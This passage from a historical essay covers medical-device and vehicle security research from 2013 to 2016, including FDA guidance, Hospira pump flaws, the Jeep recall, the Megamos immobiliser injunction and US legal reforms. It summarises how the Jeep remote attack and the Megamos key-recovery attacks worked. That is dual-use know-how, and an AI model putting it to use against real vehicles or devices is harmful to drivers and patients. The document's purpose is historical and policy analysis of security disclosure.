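Rios and McCorkle took the list to the government rather than presenting it publicly. On 13 June 2013, the Department of Homeland Security's team for industrial control systems published an alert that did not name the products. The FDA issued a safety notice the same day, advising makers and hospitals to restrict access to their devices and explaining how to report a suspected security problem. Neither agency knew of any attack that had used the passwords, and neither ordered a maker to remove them. Rios kept testing hospital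 equipment, and his work on Hospira drug pumps led to a much more forceful FDA warning in 2015.

### What the FDA guidance asked for

The FDA released its draft guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, in the same week as the password alert. The agency had started preparing the draft before that week, so the alert is very unlikely to have caused it. The FDA issued the final version on 2 October 2014.

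In both versions, FDA asked makers to consider security while designing a device. It recommended that they list what needed protecting and what could go wrong, estimate how likely an attack was and how badly it could hurt a patient, and then choose protections and judge the remaining risk. FDA now addressed deliberate threats as well as accidental ones, as GAO had asked. The 2014 version organized this work around five functions from a general framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published that February: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

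The guidance suggested that devices check who is using them, log users out after a time, avoid built-in passwords and accept only software updates they can verify as genuine. It also suggested that they detect and record security problems, and keep their critical functions working during an attack. The amount of protection needed would depend on a device's use, so a life-supporting machine on a hospital network would need more than a heart monitor with no connection.

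The FDA also said that security controls should not unreasonably get in the way of a doctor in an emergency, a problem that had troubled the defibrillator researchers. It added that a device for use at home might need different controls from one in a hospital.

In the premarket submission, the maker should include:

- an analysis of the deliberate and accidental security risks it had considered;
- a table linking each risk to the protection against it;
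- a summary of its plan for supplying tested software updates over the device's life;
- a summary of how it keeps the software free of tampering until the device leaves its control;
- instructions for users on protections such as firewalls and antivirus software.

Neither the draft nor the final guidance was binding. Each page of the final document carried the words "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", and the existing law on safety and effectiveness did not mention cybersecurity. A reviewer could delay an application by asking questions, but could not reject a device merely because its maker had ignored the guidance. Gaffney overstated the draft's legal force in writing that industry "will be required" to assess threats and that the FDA might block devices without sufficient proof of security.

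The guidance also applied only to devices not yet on the market, so a hospital already using one of the 300 devices Rios and McCorkle had identified gained no new right to have it repaired.

### Whether the warnings did more harm than good

Manufacturers and some patients thought the publicity itself was dangerous. Wanda Moebius of the Advanced Medical Technology Association, an industry group, told Robertson that the risk of someone hacking a patient's glucose monitor was "extraordinarily small" and that going without a monitor was more dangerous. Hanselman (2011), a blogger with diabetes, made a similar complaint in *Hackers can kill Diabetics with Insulin Pumps from a half mile away* and accused journalists of fearmongering. Radcliffe wrote to him to object, and Hanselman added their emails to the post. Manufacturers told GAO that a criminal attack would require a rare set of circumstances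 and that the possibility should not overshadow the devices' benefits to patients.

They were right about the balance of risks for an individual patient. Hundreds of thousands of people relied on pumps, and nobody knew of an attack on any of these patients. Jha, one of the researchers who had hijacked a pump, agreed that the benefits of pumps and pacemakers "far outweigh the remote risks posed by possible hackers". He still wanted protection in place before anyone repeated the laboratory attacks on real patients. Makers took years to redesign a device and patients used each one for years, so waiting for the first victim would have left many people with vulnerable devices afterwards.

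The lack of known attacks was also weaker evidence of security than it seemed. For *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, Daniel Kramer, Fu and colleagues searched decades of FDA records and found no recall or injury report directly linked to a security problem. They also tested the reporting system. One of them reported a software vulnerability in an automated external defibrillator in July 2011, and the FDA took nine months to process the report and make it public (R&D World, *Better systems needed for medical device cybersecurity*, 2012). Participants in an advisory board panel noted that hospitals also had a reason to keep quiet, because reporting a problem could expose them to liability (Secure Medicine, *NIST explores economic incentives for medical device cybersecurity*, 2012).

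Fear of an attack affected the treatment of at least one patient, though he kept his implant. Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, revealed in 2013 that his doctor had disabled his defibrillator's wireless function in 2007 in case an assassin used it. Another patient, commenting under Schneier's *FDA Guidance on Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2014), wanted both security and usable data from a pump and glucose monitor, and added that "being dumb" was the biggest threat.

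Medtronic's first response to Radcliffe suggests that a private report might not have achieved much. The publicity had some effect on device makers, who told GAO that the demonstrations had led them to change their testing. One said it was now designing devices with malicious attacks in mind. But these were the companies' own accounts, and GAO did not test the new designs.

### I Am The Cavalry

By 2013, researchers knew how to get attention for their findings but often had no regular contact with the engineers and officials who could act on them. Joshua Corman and Nicholas Percoco started I Am The Cavalry at that summer's hacker conferences in Las Vegas to build that contact. The name came from their view that nobody else was coming to the rescue. The loose group of volunteers focused on products whose failure could injure people, chiefly medical devices, cars, home electronics and public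 infrastructure.

The group encouraged researchers to talk to makers and regulators about patient safety, which both already cared about, and to offer help instead of just exposing mistakes. In August 2014 it published an open letter to carmakers with five requests, none of which required a regulator to predict the next attack: design for safety, work with outside researchers, record evidence of failures, provide prompt security updates, and separate critical systems from the rest.

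That October, three weeks after issuing its final guidance, the FDA held a two-day public workshop on device cybersecurity with the Department of Homeland Security. Researchers, including people from I Am The Cavalry, met with manufacturers, hospitals and officials. The group's influence is difficult to separate from that of Fu and others who had been advising the government for years, and the guidance was already finished. The group contributed instead to the working relationships that followed.

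Radcliffe's own practice changed in the same direction. When he found that a stranger could trigger insulin doses from another company's pump, he and his employer reported the flaw to the maker, Animas, and to CERT/CC, the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security before publishing. Animas was notifying patients and recommending precautions by the time Rapid7 (2016) released the details.

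## 2015: the Jeep recall and the FDA warning on a hospital drug pump

In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network. A week later, the FDA urged hospitals to stop using a drug pump that another researcher had learned to operate remotely. Neither the FDA nor the vehicle safety regulator knew of anyone harmed by such an attack. They had no security rules to enforce, so both used their existing powers over faulty products.

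### The wired attacks of 2013

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek assumed the university teams were right that an attacker could get into a car remotely, and wanted to know what the attacker could do next. With a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, they connected a laptop to a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius. They showed in *Adventures In Automotive Networks And Control Units* (2013) that they could control the steering, brakes and acceleration in some circumstances.

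Controlling the steering was new. Carmakers had begun selling cars that could park themselves or stay in lane, and the steering unit in these cars had to accept commands from the internal network. Unlike the university teams, Miller and Valasek also identified the cars and published their tools and the exact messages they had sent. NHTSA later used the tools in its own testing.

Carmakers objected, as they had in 2010, that the attackers needed to be inside the car. Toyota said that the industry was concentrating on wireless attacks from outside: "We believe our systems are robust and secure." Miller and Valasek therefore looked for a car they could attack wirelessly. They compared the designs of many models and picked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which was within their budget. It was one of three models that had many entry points for attackers, a simple internal network and features that let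 a computer move the car.

### How the remote attack on the Jeep worked

Valasek and Miller got into the Jeep through Uconnect, the touchscreen unit that ran its radio and navigation. The unit, made by the supplier Harman, connected to the internet through the mobile carrier Sprint. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) reports that programs inside the unit passed requests to one another through a message service that also accepted requests from outside without a password.

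They first reached the service through the car's Wi-Fi hotspot, but its range was only about 32 metres, and they doubted that many owners paid the $34.99 a month it cost. Then they found that the service also accepted connections over the cellular network. They bought miniature cell towers on eBay because they expected Sprint to block connections between customers' devices, but they didn't need them. Any device on Sprint's network could contact any other in the country, and Valasek connected from Pittsburgh to the Jeep in St. Louis.

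The researchers could then take full control of the unit with four lines of code, because part of the navigation software had a function that ran any command it received. They could follow the car by GPS, change the fan speed, turn up the radio and disable the volume knob.

Reaching the driving controls was much harder. Uconnect's main processor could not send messages onto the car's internal networks itself. It could only tell a second chip in the unit to send messages from a fixed list. That chip was connected to both networks, including the one with the brakes, steering and engine, so the researchers replaced its software with a version that would send any message. Mechanics normally installed updates to this chip from a USB stick, but the researchers found a way to start one without it, and the chip did not check whether the new software was genuine. The update took about 25 seconds and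 restarted the unit, which a driver might notice, and a mistake could have ruined the unit.

The researchers could then use ordinary messages, which control units exchange all the time, to work the turn signals and door locks and show a false engine speed. They could also stop the engine or disable the brakes with diagnostic messages, which mechanics use, but most control units ignore these messages above about 5 to 10 miles per hour.

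The Jeep also had some protection against false steering commands, because its steering switched off parking assistance when it received conflicting messages. The Prius had followed whichever message arrived more often, so the researchers only had to send theirs faster. On the Jeep, they had to use a diagnostic message to silence the real parking unit, which again limited the attack to low speeds. At the time of the WIRED article they could steer only when the Jeep was in reverse, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015).

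Some attacks did work at high speed. For the WIRED article, Miller and Valasek disabled the transmission while the reporter was driving on an interstate highway. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes his account of a near miss with a truck before he rolled down an exit ramp and restarted the car.

The researchers also searched Sprint's network for other cars with the same open service, without breaking into them. One search found 2,695 vehicles and only 21 duplicates, which meant that many more had not been found. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, from how many of the animals they catch are already marked. The researchers estimated that between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable, which proved much too low. They also warned that someone could write a program that spread by itself from car to car.

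### From a quiet update to a recall

Fiat Chrysler already knew about the open connection. FCA US (2015), its American company, told NHTSA in a chronology that a third party's security test had revealed it in January 2014. Harman started on improvements immediately, and some went into new 2015 models that July. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models waited another year. The company's chronology and the researchers' paper together give this sequence:

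| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Fiat Chrysler learns of the open connection |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek report the exposed message service |
| March 2015 | They report that they can reprogram the second chip, and say they will present the work in August |
| May 2015 | They report that the attack works over the cellular network |
| 15 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler tells NHTSA that it plans to offer owners an update |
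| 16 July | It releases the update |
| 20 July | NHTSA receives the researchers' paper |
| 21 July | WIRED publishes its article, and NHTSA asks for a safety recall |
| 22–23 July | Sprint tests a block on the connection, then applies it nationwide |
| 23 July | Fiat Chrysler files the recall |
| 24 July | NHTSA opens an inquiry into the recall |

Fiat Chrysler offered the update of 16 July as a free service and had approved the campaign as an extended warranty programme, not a recall. Owners had to download the update to a USB stick and install it themselves, or visit a dealer. The company planned to write to them about it.

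NHTSA said publicly that it had encouraged the recall, and its head, Mark Rosekind, called the result "an important precedent" (Carrier Management, 2015). According to the chronology, NHTSA's defects office asked FCA US on 21 July to carry out the campaign as a safety recall. The company agreed within two days, so NHTSA never had to try to order one. FCA US wrote that the request came despite confirmation that the network block had removed the long-range risk. By the company's own dates, however, Sprint did not finish testing the block until the day after the request.

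The timing is strong evidence that the outside research turned a service update into a recall. It is harder to tell whether the publicity or the technical detail prompted the change. NHTSA had known about the problem since 15 July, but it received the researchers' paper only a day before the article appeared.

Fiat Chrysler was also in a poor position to refuse the request, which a carmaker with a better recall record might have resisted for longer. On 2 July, NHTSA had held a public hearing on the company's handling of 23 recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles, according to a speech by Transportation Secretary Foxx. Days after the Jeep recall, the company agreed to a $105 million penalty over its recall performance, and the Department of Transportation announced that the company would also have to hire an independent monitor for three years.

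### Why the company denied a defect

The word "defect" mattered because a carmaker must notify NHTSA within five days of discovering a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Fiat Chrysler had waited 18 months (Claims Journal, 2015). If the open connection was a safety defect in January 2014, the company had probably broken the law. Fiat Chrysler said it had told NHTSA "in a reasonable and timely manner".

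On 23 July an internal committee at FCA US decided that the vulnerability was not a defect under the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, but that the company would conduct a safety recall anyway "as an abundance of caution". A later version of the formal filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), says only that the company "has not made a determination" that the vulnerability is a defect. Yet FCA US's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, says that the company "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists". The letter probably used this wording because it was a notice under the Act, so it is weak evidence that the company had changed its mind.

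Some of the company's other arguments are weak. It said in its recall report that exploiting the flaw required physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. The researchers did need both to develop the attack on their own Jeep, but they could then use it on a stranger's car without touching it. A spokesman told Claims Journal that the precise method was unknown before July. The company may not have had every detail until it received the paper that month, but by May the researchers had told it about the open service, the reprogrammed chip and the cellular connection.

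The company also objected to the publication of "how-to" information that could help criminals. Miller and Valasek published a great deal of it in August, including working code. By then the update was available and Sprint had blocked the connection, so an attacker would have needed to get close to a car that still had the old software.

Because the campaign was a recall, Fiat Chrysler mailed owners a USB stick with the update and had to report its progress to NHTSA every quarter. By July 2017 it had repaired 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles, or almost 99%, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). It eventually updated some of them remotely. GM had taken almost five years to repair OnStar without a recall, and its customers had no such public record to check.

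### NHTSA's inquiry into the repair

NHTSA opened inquiry RQ15-004 the day after Fiat Chrysler filed the recall (*ODI Resume*, 2015). The agency wanted to know whether the recall covered every affected vehicle, whether the repair worked and whether the cars had other vulnerabilities. In August Fiat Chrysler added 7,810 Jeep Renegades under a second recall.

In a letter that September, NHTSA (2015) demanded a wide range of information about how the company handled security. It asked for:

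- the security standards and risk assessments used in designing the cars;
- the final reports of all penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system;
- the company's methods for detecting, recording and investigating attacks;
- an explanation of how Uconnect checked that new software came from an authorised source.

NHTSA relied on its general power to investigate under the vehicle safety law. Failing to answer could cost the company up to $7,000 a day, to a maximum of $17.35 million. The agency could therefore make a carmaker explain its security in detail after something had gone wrong, but it had no standard for judging the answers.

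NHTSA closed the inquiry in January 2016. Its *ODI Resume* (2016) lists 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them made after the WIRED article. Most concerned features such as the radio or air conditioning, but three involved stalled engines and one involved sudden acceleration. NHTSA confirmed none of them as an attack. This is only modestly reassuring, because a Senate report had found that just two of 16 carmakers could detect and respond to a hacking attack.

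Further testing during the recall had revealed more vulnerabilities, which Sprint or Fiat Chrysler fixed. NHTSA concluded that the repairs appeared to have removed the risk of remote attacks on the driving controls. It also checked radios that Harman supplied to other carmakers and found them not vulnerable, according to Associated Press' *Feds* (2016). But the agency did not accept Fiat Chrysler's legal position, writing that closing the inquiry was not a finding "that a safety-related defect does not exist".

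### Billy Rios and the Hospira pumps

The case against Hospira's drug pumps had begun in the autumn of 2013, when the Mayo Clinic invited about a dozen security experts to spend a week trying to hack some 40 medical devices. They included Billy Rios, who had helped find the built-in passwords in 300 devices. *It's Way Too Easy to Hack the Hospital* (Reel and Robertson, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Every day, it was like every device on the menu got crushed." The clinic responded by requiring security tests before it bought a device, but Rios knew that few hospitals had the money or influence to do the same.

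At home, Rios bought a Hospira Symbiq infusion pump on eBay for about $100. An infusion pump delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's vein at a set rate. He connected the pump to a network as a hospital would and found that he could press its touchscreen buttons remotely. He could make it empty a whole vial into a patient. A nurse beside the bed might notice and stop it, but he said staff watching from a central station would not.

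In the spring of 2014 Rios reported his findings to ICS-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's team for industrial control systems. The department told the FDA, which forwarded the report to Hospira. Rios had suggested that the company check whether its other pumps had the same flaws. When he asked about progress that summer, the department replied that Hospira was "not interested in verifying that other pumps are vulnerable".

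Soon afterwards, Rios spent two weeks in hospital with complications from minor surgery, attached to another company's infusion pump. The patient in the next bed had a Hospira pump. Rios considered warning him but decided not to. After he was discharged, he made a video of himself operating the Symbiq remotely and sent it to both agencies with sample code so they could repeat the attack. "The FDA seems to literally be waiting for someone to be killed," he said.

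The first public warning concerned a different model, the LifeCare PCA. Anyone who connected to one of its network ports got full control of its communications module without a password, according to ICS-CERT's *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities* (2015). An attacker could also change the drug library, the file that sets safe dose limits for each drug. Hospira said that nobody could operate the pump remotely, because a clinician had to enter the dose at the pump. Rios disagreed, saying in a WIRED report that The Investigators reposted that he had found ways to change the dose itself and had told Hospira and the FDA in 2014.

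ICS-CERT had been working with Hospira on the LifeCare since May 2014 and published the warning a year later because others had already made the flaws public. The FDA issued its own notice that month. Rios wrote in a blog post that the authorities had ignored him until a second researcher published similar findings, according to Fortune (2015). Hospira was still waiting for the FDA to review a corrected version. It had submitted that version in December 2014, and more than 55,000 of the existing pumps were in use, according to MD+DI (2015).

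In June, Rios publicly named other Hospira pumps in which he had found the same flaws. *Security Researcher Says Additional Hospira Infusion Pumps Vulnerable to Hacking* (Gaffney, 2015) reported that the FDA had asked him to hold the information back, but he refused because he thought hospitals needed to know. In a blog post quoted in the BBC's *Hospital drug pumps are hackable, experts warn*, Rios wrote that several models used identical software in the part that connected to the network, and even the same secret keys. ICS-CERT's *Hospira Plum A+ and Symbiq Infusion Systems Vulnerabilities* (2015) largely supported him two days later, although Hospira had not confirmed all of his claims about the Plum A+.

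### The FDA notice of 31 July 2015

The most serious finding, which Hospira confirmed, was that the Symbiq could be controlled remotely. ICS-CERT shared the finding on a restricted website on 23 June and published it about a month later in *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015). ICS-CERT judged that an attacker would need only medium skill.

On 31 July the FDA told hospitals that an unauthorised user could change the dose and strongly encouraged them to stop using the pump. According to *FDA warns of security flaw in Hospira infusion pumps* (Finkle, 2015), it was the first time the agency had advised hospitals to stop using a device because of a cybersecurity vulnerability. Suzanne Schwartz, who coordinated the FDA's work on device security, called it the first time the agency had singled out a product over cybersecurity, but the LifeCare notice in May had already done that.

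Until hospitals could replace the pumps, the FDA suggested disconnecting them from the network. But staff would then have to update the drug library on each pump by hand, which was slow and made errors more likely.

Hospira offered Symbiq customers an update that closed the open ports, but argued that hospital firewalls were the main defence against tampering and that nobody had broken into one of its pumps in a clinical setting. TrapX, a security company with a commercial interest in finding problems, had put decoy medical devices on the networks of more than 60 hospitals and reported that every hospital had real devices infected with malicious software. Although the attackers seemed to want patient records, the finding undermined Hospira's argument that firewalls would protect its pumps.

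The notice had a limited effect on Hospira because the company was already retiring the Symbiq. It had announced the retirement in May 2013, according to MD+DI's *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses* (2015). SC Magazine attributed the decision to the FDA's concerns about quality, not security. Hospira formally retired the pump on 31 May 2015 and planned to remove the last ones by December. The FDA therefore mostly asked hospitals to give up the pump somewhat sooner than planned, though it also warned them against buying one from other sellers.

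This makes the Symbiq a poor guide to what the FDA would have done about a pump still on sale. In its May notice, the agency did not urge hospitals to stop using the LifeCare, even though the pump had serious flaws and tens of thousands were in use. The agency may have been reluctant to disrupt care, or may have thought the LifeCare less dangerous because Hospira denied that anyone could operate it remotely.

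### What the two cases settled in law

The Jeep recall showed that NHTSA could use its defect powers on a vulnerability before anyone was hurt. But Fiat Chrysler agreed to the agency's request for a recall while denying that there was a defect, so no court or hearing decided whether a carmaker must recall a vehicle because of a security flaw. Another carmaker could still argue that such a flaw was not a defect. The recall also did not require Fiat Chrysler or any other company to design future models more securely. On the day the WIRED article appeared, two senators introduced a bill to require security rules for cars.

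The FDA notice had even less legal force. *Class 1 Recall* (Payne, 2015), a repost of the notice on a website for hospital technicians, used the FDA's term for the most serious kind of recall as its headline, but the text it reproduced does not mention a recall. Hospitals could keep using the pump, and Hospira did not have to repair the ones already in hospitals or prove that its other models were safe. Mike Ahmadi, another device researcher, said researchers realised then that the FDA "really was a toothless dragon in this situation".

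Rios concluded that researchers had to name companies publicly. A 2013 government alert about devices with built-in passwords did not name the roughly 40 makers, and Rios said two years later that none of them had fixed the problem. This is only his account, and naming Hospira did not force the company to act either. But naming it did get a specific warning to hospitals using the pump, which the 2013 alert could not do.

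## 2013 to 2022: legal protection for researchers and company programmes for receiving their reports

Researchers who named a company, as Rios had decided to do, could also face legal action from it. They could break US copyright law by examining the software in a car they owned, and a court could stop them from publishing what they found. Between 2015 and 2022 the US government reduced these legal risks, and several manufacturers set up programmes to receive researchers' reports. In 2016, however, one security company took its findings to an investor betting that the manufacturer's shares would fall, instead of reporting them to the manufacturer.

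### How testing a product could break the law

Congress added section 1201 to copyright law in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The section generally prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024). The software in a car or an insulin pump is normally copyrighted, and encryption or a password can be such a measure. A researcher who bypassed one could therefore break the law even without selling or sharing a copy of the software.

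Congress had written permanent exceptions for encryption research and security testing into the law, but researchers considered them too narrow. The exception for security testing requires permission from the owner or operator of the computer. It also depends partly on whether the researcher used the results solely to protect that owner or operator, or shared them directly with the developer. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015), researchers told the Office that the owner could be hard to identify when the same software ran in many products, and that they published their work to protect everyone.

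The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer misuse, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation to obtain information, commit fraud or cause damage. It covers any computer connected to the internet. Someone testing their own pump on a bench probably faces little legal risk under the Act. But many products exchange data with their maker's servers, and a researcher who traces that data to the servers may be accessing someone else's computer.

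### The Volkswagen injunction

In England, Volkswagen used a different area of law, the protection of confidential information, to delay publication of *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) by two years. The paper examined a chip used in the immobilisers of many Volkswagen, Audi, Fiat, Honda and Volvo cars. These immobilisers keep the engine from starting unless a chip in the car key proves by radio that it holds the right 96-bit secret key. The researchers began the work after police told them that thieves were stealing cars in ways nobody could explain.

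They worked out the chip's secret algorithm from the software that came with Tango Programmer, a commercial tool, and developed three attacks:

- The first worked on any car with the chip. An attacker recorded two exchanges between car and key, then calculated the secret key. This took a great deal of computing, though much less than a 96-bit key should require, because the algorithm's internal state was only 56 bits long.
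- The second took 30 minutes. Many chips let anyone overwrite the secret key 16 bits at a time, so an attacker could work it out in pieces, with fewer than 200,000 attempts. The researchers started several cars this way.
- The third took a few minutes on a laptop, once the attacker had prepared a large table of results. It worked because some carmakers had chosen weak keys, such as ones beginning with 32 zeros.

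Owners with the right equipment could block the second attack by changing a setting on the chip. The first was much harder to prevent because the algorithm needed a complete redesign.

The researchers told the chip's manufacturer about their findings in November 2012 and Volkswagen in May 2013, according to Bitdefender's *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper*. They were due to present the paper that August. Volkswagen asked them to remove the algorithm, and when they refused, the company went to the High Court in London. On 25 June 2013 the court ordered them not to publish the paper's technical contents, as Verdult and colleagues explained in a notice they published in its place.

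English courts had previously allowed people to take apart a product they had bought and learn its secrets. But according to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, the judge, Colin Birss, thought Volkswagen had raised enough doubt about the origins of Tango Programmer that it was likely to win at trial. He recognised the value of academic free speech, but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars".

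Volkswagen had a reasonable case for some delay, since it had learned of the problem only a few months before the conference and could not quickly replace the chips in millions of keys. Its case for a two-year delay was weaker because, according to the researchers, the software had been on the internet since 2009. Criminals could have studied it too, and the order did nothing to stop them. The paper appeared in August 2015, after Volkswagen accepted a version with one sentence removed. The order was interim, pending a trial, so it did not settle whether the researchers had acted unlawfully.

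### The 2015 copyright exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the 2015 round, academic researchers requested an exemption for security research on all software, according to the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested one for vehicles, and the Medical Device Research Coalition, a group of patients and researchers, requested one for implants and the equipment that monitors them.

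EFF (2015) argued in its filing that section 1201 cast "a legal cloud" over otherwise lawful research. Charlie Miller, one of the two Jeep researchers, wrote that he lived "in constant fear" of manufacturers using the DMCA to stop his work. He told the Copyright Office in May 2015 that other researchers were avoiding the field because of the law.

The medical coalition was more worried about future research. Most earlier research on implants had not involved section 1201, because the devices had no digital locks to break. But if makers followed the FDA's 2014 guidance and added locks, independent researchers would need to break them to test whether they worked, which section 1201 could have made illegal.

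General Motors, John Deere, the main carmakers' associations and AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposed exemptions. They argued that researchers could get permission, since companies already worked with universities and security firms. GM considered the chilling effect on research hypothetical and pointed to researchers who had continued a study despite a legal threat from Texas Instruments.

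One of the device makers' examples weakens their argument. They cited a company that hired three security firms to examine an insulin pump after realising that someone could attack it. This was probably Medtronic, which sought outside help after Radcliffe and Jack publicly hacked its pumps without permission. GM had learned of the OnStar flaws from independent academics.

The opponents had a better argument about what happens after publication. GM noted that many owners never bring their cars in for recall repairs. The Intellectual Property Owners Association, which represents patent and copyright owners, warned that an implant might stay in a patient for 15 years, and that developing a fix and getting FDA approval could take one or two years. Opponents wanted to require researchers to tell the manufacturer before publishing. Researchers replied that companies could then ignore them, and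 that such a rule would restrict free speech. The Register decided that opinion was too divided for her to set a disclosure rule.

The Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the FDA expressed significant reservations. According to a U.S. Copyright Office list of correspondence, the FDA wrote on 18 August 2015, less than three weeks after it used Rios's findings to warn hospitals about the Symbiq pump. The Department of Transportation wrote on 9 September, seven weeks after its agency NHTSA asked for the Jeep recall. The department worried that researchers might not understand how their work could affect safety, or how hard it was to repair cars. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, supported a broad exemption.

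The Librarian granted a narrower one in October 2015. The Register had concluded that good-faith security research was probably a fair use of the software and that digital locks had hindered it. She also rejected the argument that research approved by manufacturers was enough, as the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2015) noted. To qualify, researchers had to:

- use a device they had acquired lawfully, and circumvent its protection solely for good-faith security research;
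- work in a controlled environment designed to avoid harm;
- use the results primarily to improve security or safety;
- break no other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act;
- test only consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, or implants and their personal monitors that no patient was using or would use.

Except for voting machines, the exemption took effect only after 12 months, to give other agencies time to respond. Exemptions last three years, so researchers could use it for only two. The conditions also excluded some of the kinds of work that had exposed these problems. A patient could not rely on the exemption to test a pump they were wearing, as Radcliffe had done. Hospital drug pumps like the ones Rios tested were neither consumer devices nor implants, so they do not seem to have been covered either.

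SC Magazine's *LOC allows auto hacking, Congress reaction uncertain* credited the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which broke that September, with finally persuading the regulators. The Librarian's published reasons for the security exemption do not mention the scandal, though it did show that carmakers could hide wrongdoing in software.

### Wider exemptions and the Justice Department's policy

In 2018 the Librarian of Congress removed the list of permitted devices, which opened the exemption to hospital equipment. The Librarian also deleted the word "controlled", so that researchers could test in more realistic conditions as long as they avoided harm. Rapid7 (2018) gave "killing a car on a highway" as an example of what was still not allowed. According to Project DISCO, the Librarian also widened a separate exemption for owners repairing their vehicles that year, to cover independent repair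 shops and the software in telematics and entertainment systems.

Researchers still lost the exemption if they broke any other law. The Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic objected in *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption* that researchers could not know every federal and state rule that might apply. The Librarian of Congress dropped this condition in 2021, while warning that the exemption was no defence under other laws. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for AI security research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

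Researchers' legal risk under computer-misuse law fell later. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not cover people who are allowed to access data but do so for an improper purpose, according to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022). On 19 May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. It defined such research as "testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability", which is almost the same wording as the 2015 copyright exemption.

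Prosecutors must now consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the Act, according to Legal News (2022). The department also said that people who look for flaws to extort a device's owner are not acting in good faith. The practical change may have been modest, since Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research (Marañon, 2022, *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases*).

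Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* pointed out that companies could still sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the Justice Department's policy binds only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors could also use their own anti-hacking laws, some of which are even broader than the federal one, according to EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022). The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains that the Librarian of Congress cannot exempt anyone from section 1201's ban on distributing tools for breaking digital locks. Researchers who publish their tools, as Miller and Valasek did, may therefore take a legal risk that those who only use them do not. None of these changes affected foreign courts, so an American researcher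 with a British co-author could still face a court order like the one Volkswagen obtained.

### Company programmes and sharing centres

A manufacturer can reduce researchers' remaining legal risk by publishing an address for reports and promising not to sue people who follow its rules. In 2014, Philips became one of the first large medical device makers to publish such a policy. Tesla began paying for reports in June 2015, at first for flaws in its websites. GM opened a programme in January 2016 through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for businesses, and Fiat Chrysler followed that July with rewards of $150 to $1,500.

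These programmes gave researchers a channel for reporting flaws, which Rios had lacked with Hospira, but the companies set the terms. GM offered no money at first. It promised not to sue researchers only if they waited to publish until it confirmed a repair, and if there was no completion date for the repair, they could not publish at all. Under such terms, the academics who attacked OnStar would have had to stay silent for almost five years. Having a programme also did not oblige a company to fix the flaws reported to it.

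The industries also set up centres where companies share information about threats. On 14 July 2015, a week before the Jeep story appeared, two carmakers' associations said they would form one by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal. It began operating around the start of 2016. The FDA had signed an agreement with a similar centre for healthcare in 2014, and its 2016 guidance on devices already sold gave makers a reason to join one.

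Such a centre can warn a carmaker about a flaw in a part that it and another carmaker buy from the same supplier. But members share the information in confidence, so customers cannot use it to demand a repair. The emptywheel blog post *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA* suggested that GM supported the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, then before Congress, because reporting a flaw to the government might prevent NHTSA from acting on it. This was speculation, and the lawyers the blog consulted did not know how the bill would work in practice.

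### St. Jude Medical, MedSec and Muddy Waters

On 25 August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters said that heart implants made by St. Jude Medical had serious vulnerabilities. It had sold the company's shares short, so it would profit if the price fell. The findings came from MedSec, a security start-up whose pay depended partly on how much Muddy Waters made. MedSec had tested implants from several makers and had not told St. Jude first. Its chief executive, Justine Bone, argued that St. Jude had a poor record on security and would have buried a private report.

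The attacks relied on Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that collects readings from the implant by radio and sends them to the patient's doctor. MedSec bought used transmitters online and studied how they communicated with the implants. Muddy Waters claimed that a nearby attacker could make an implant malfunction or drain its battery, and predicted that repairs would take about two years. It withheld the technical details. St. Jude's shares fell about 5% that day, while its $25 billion sale to Abbott was pending.

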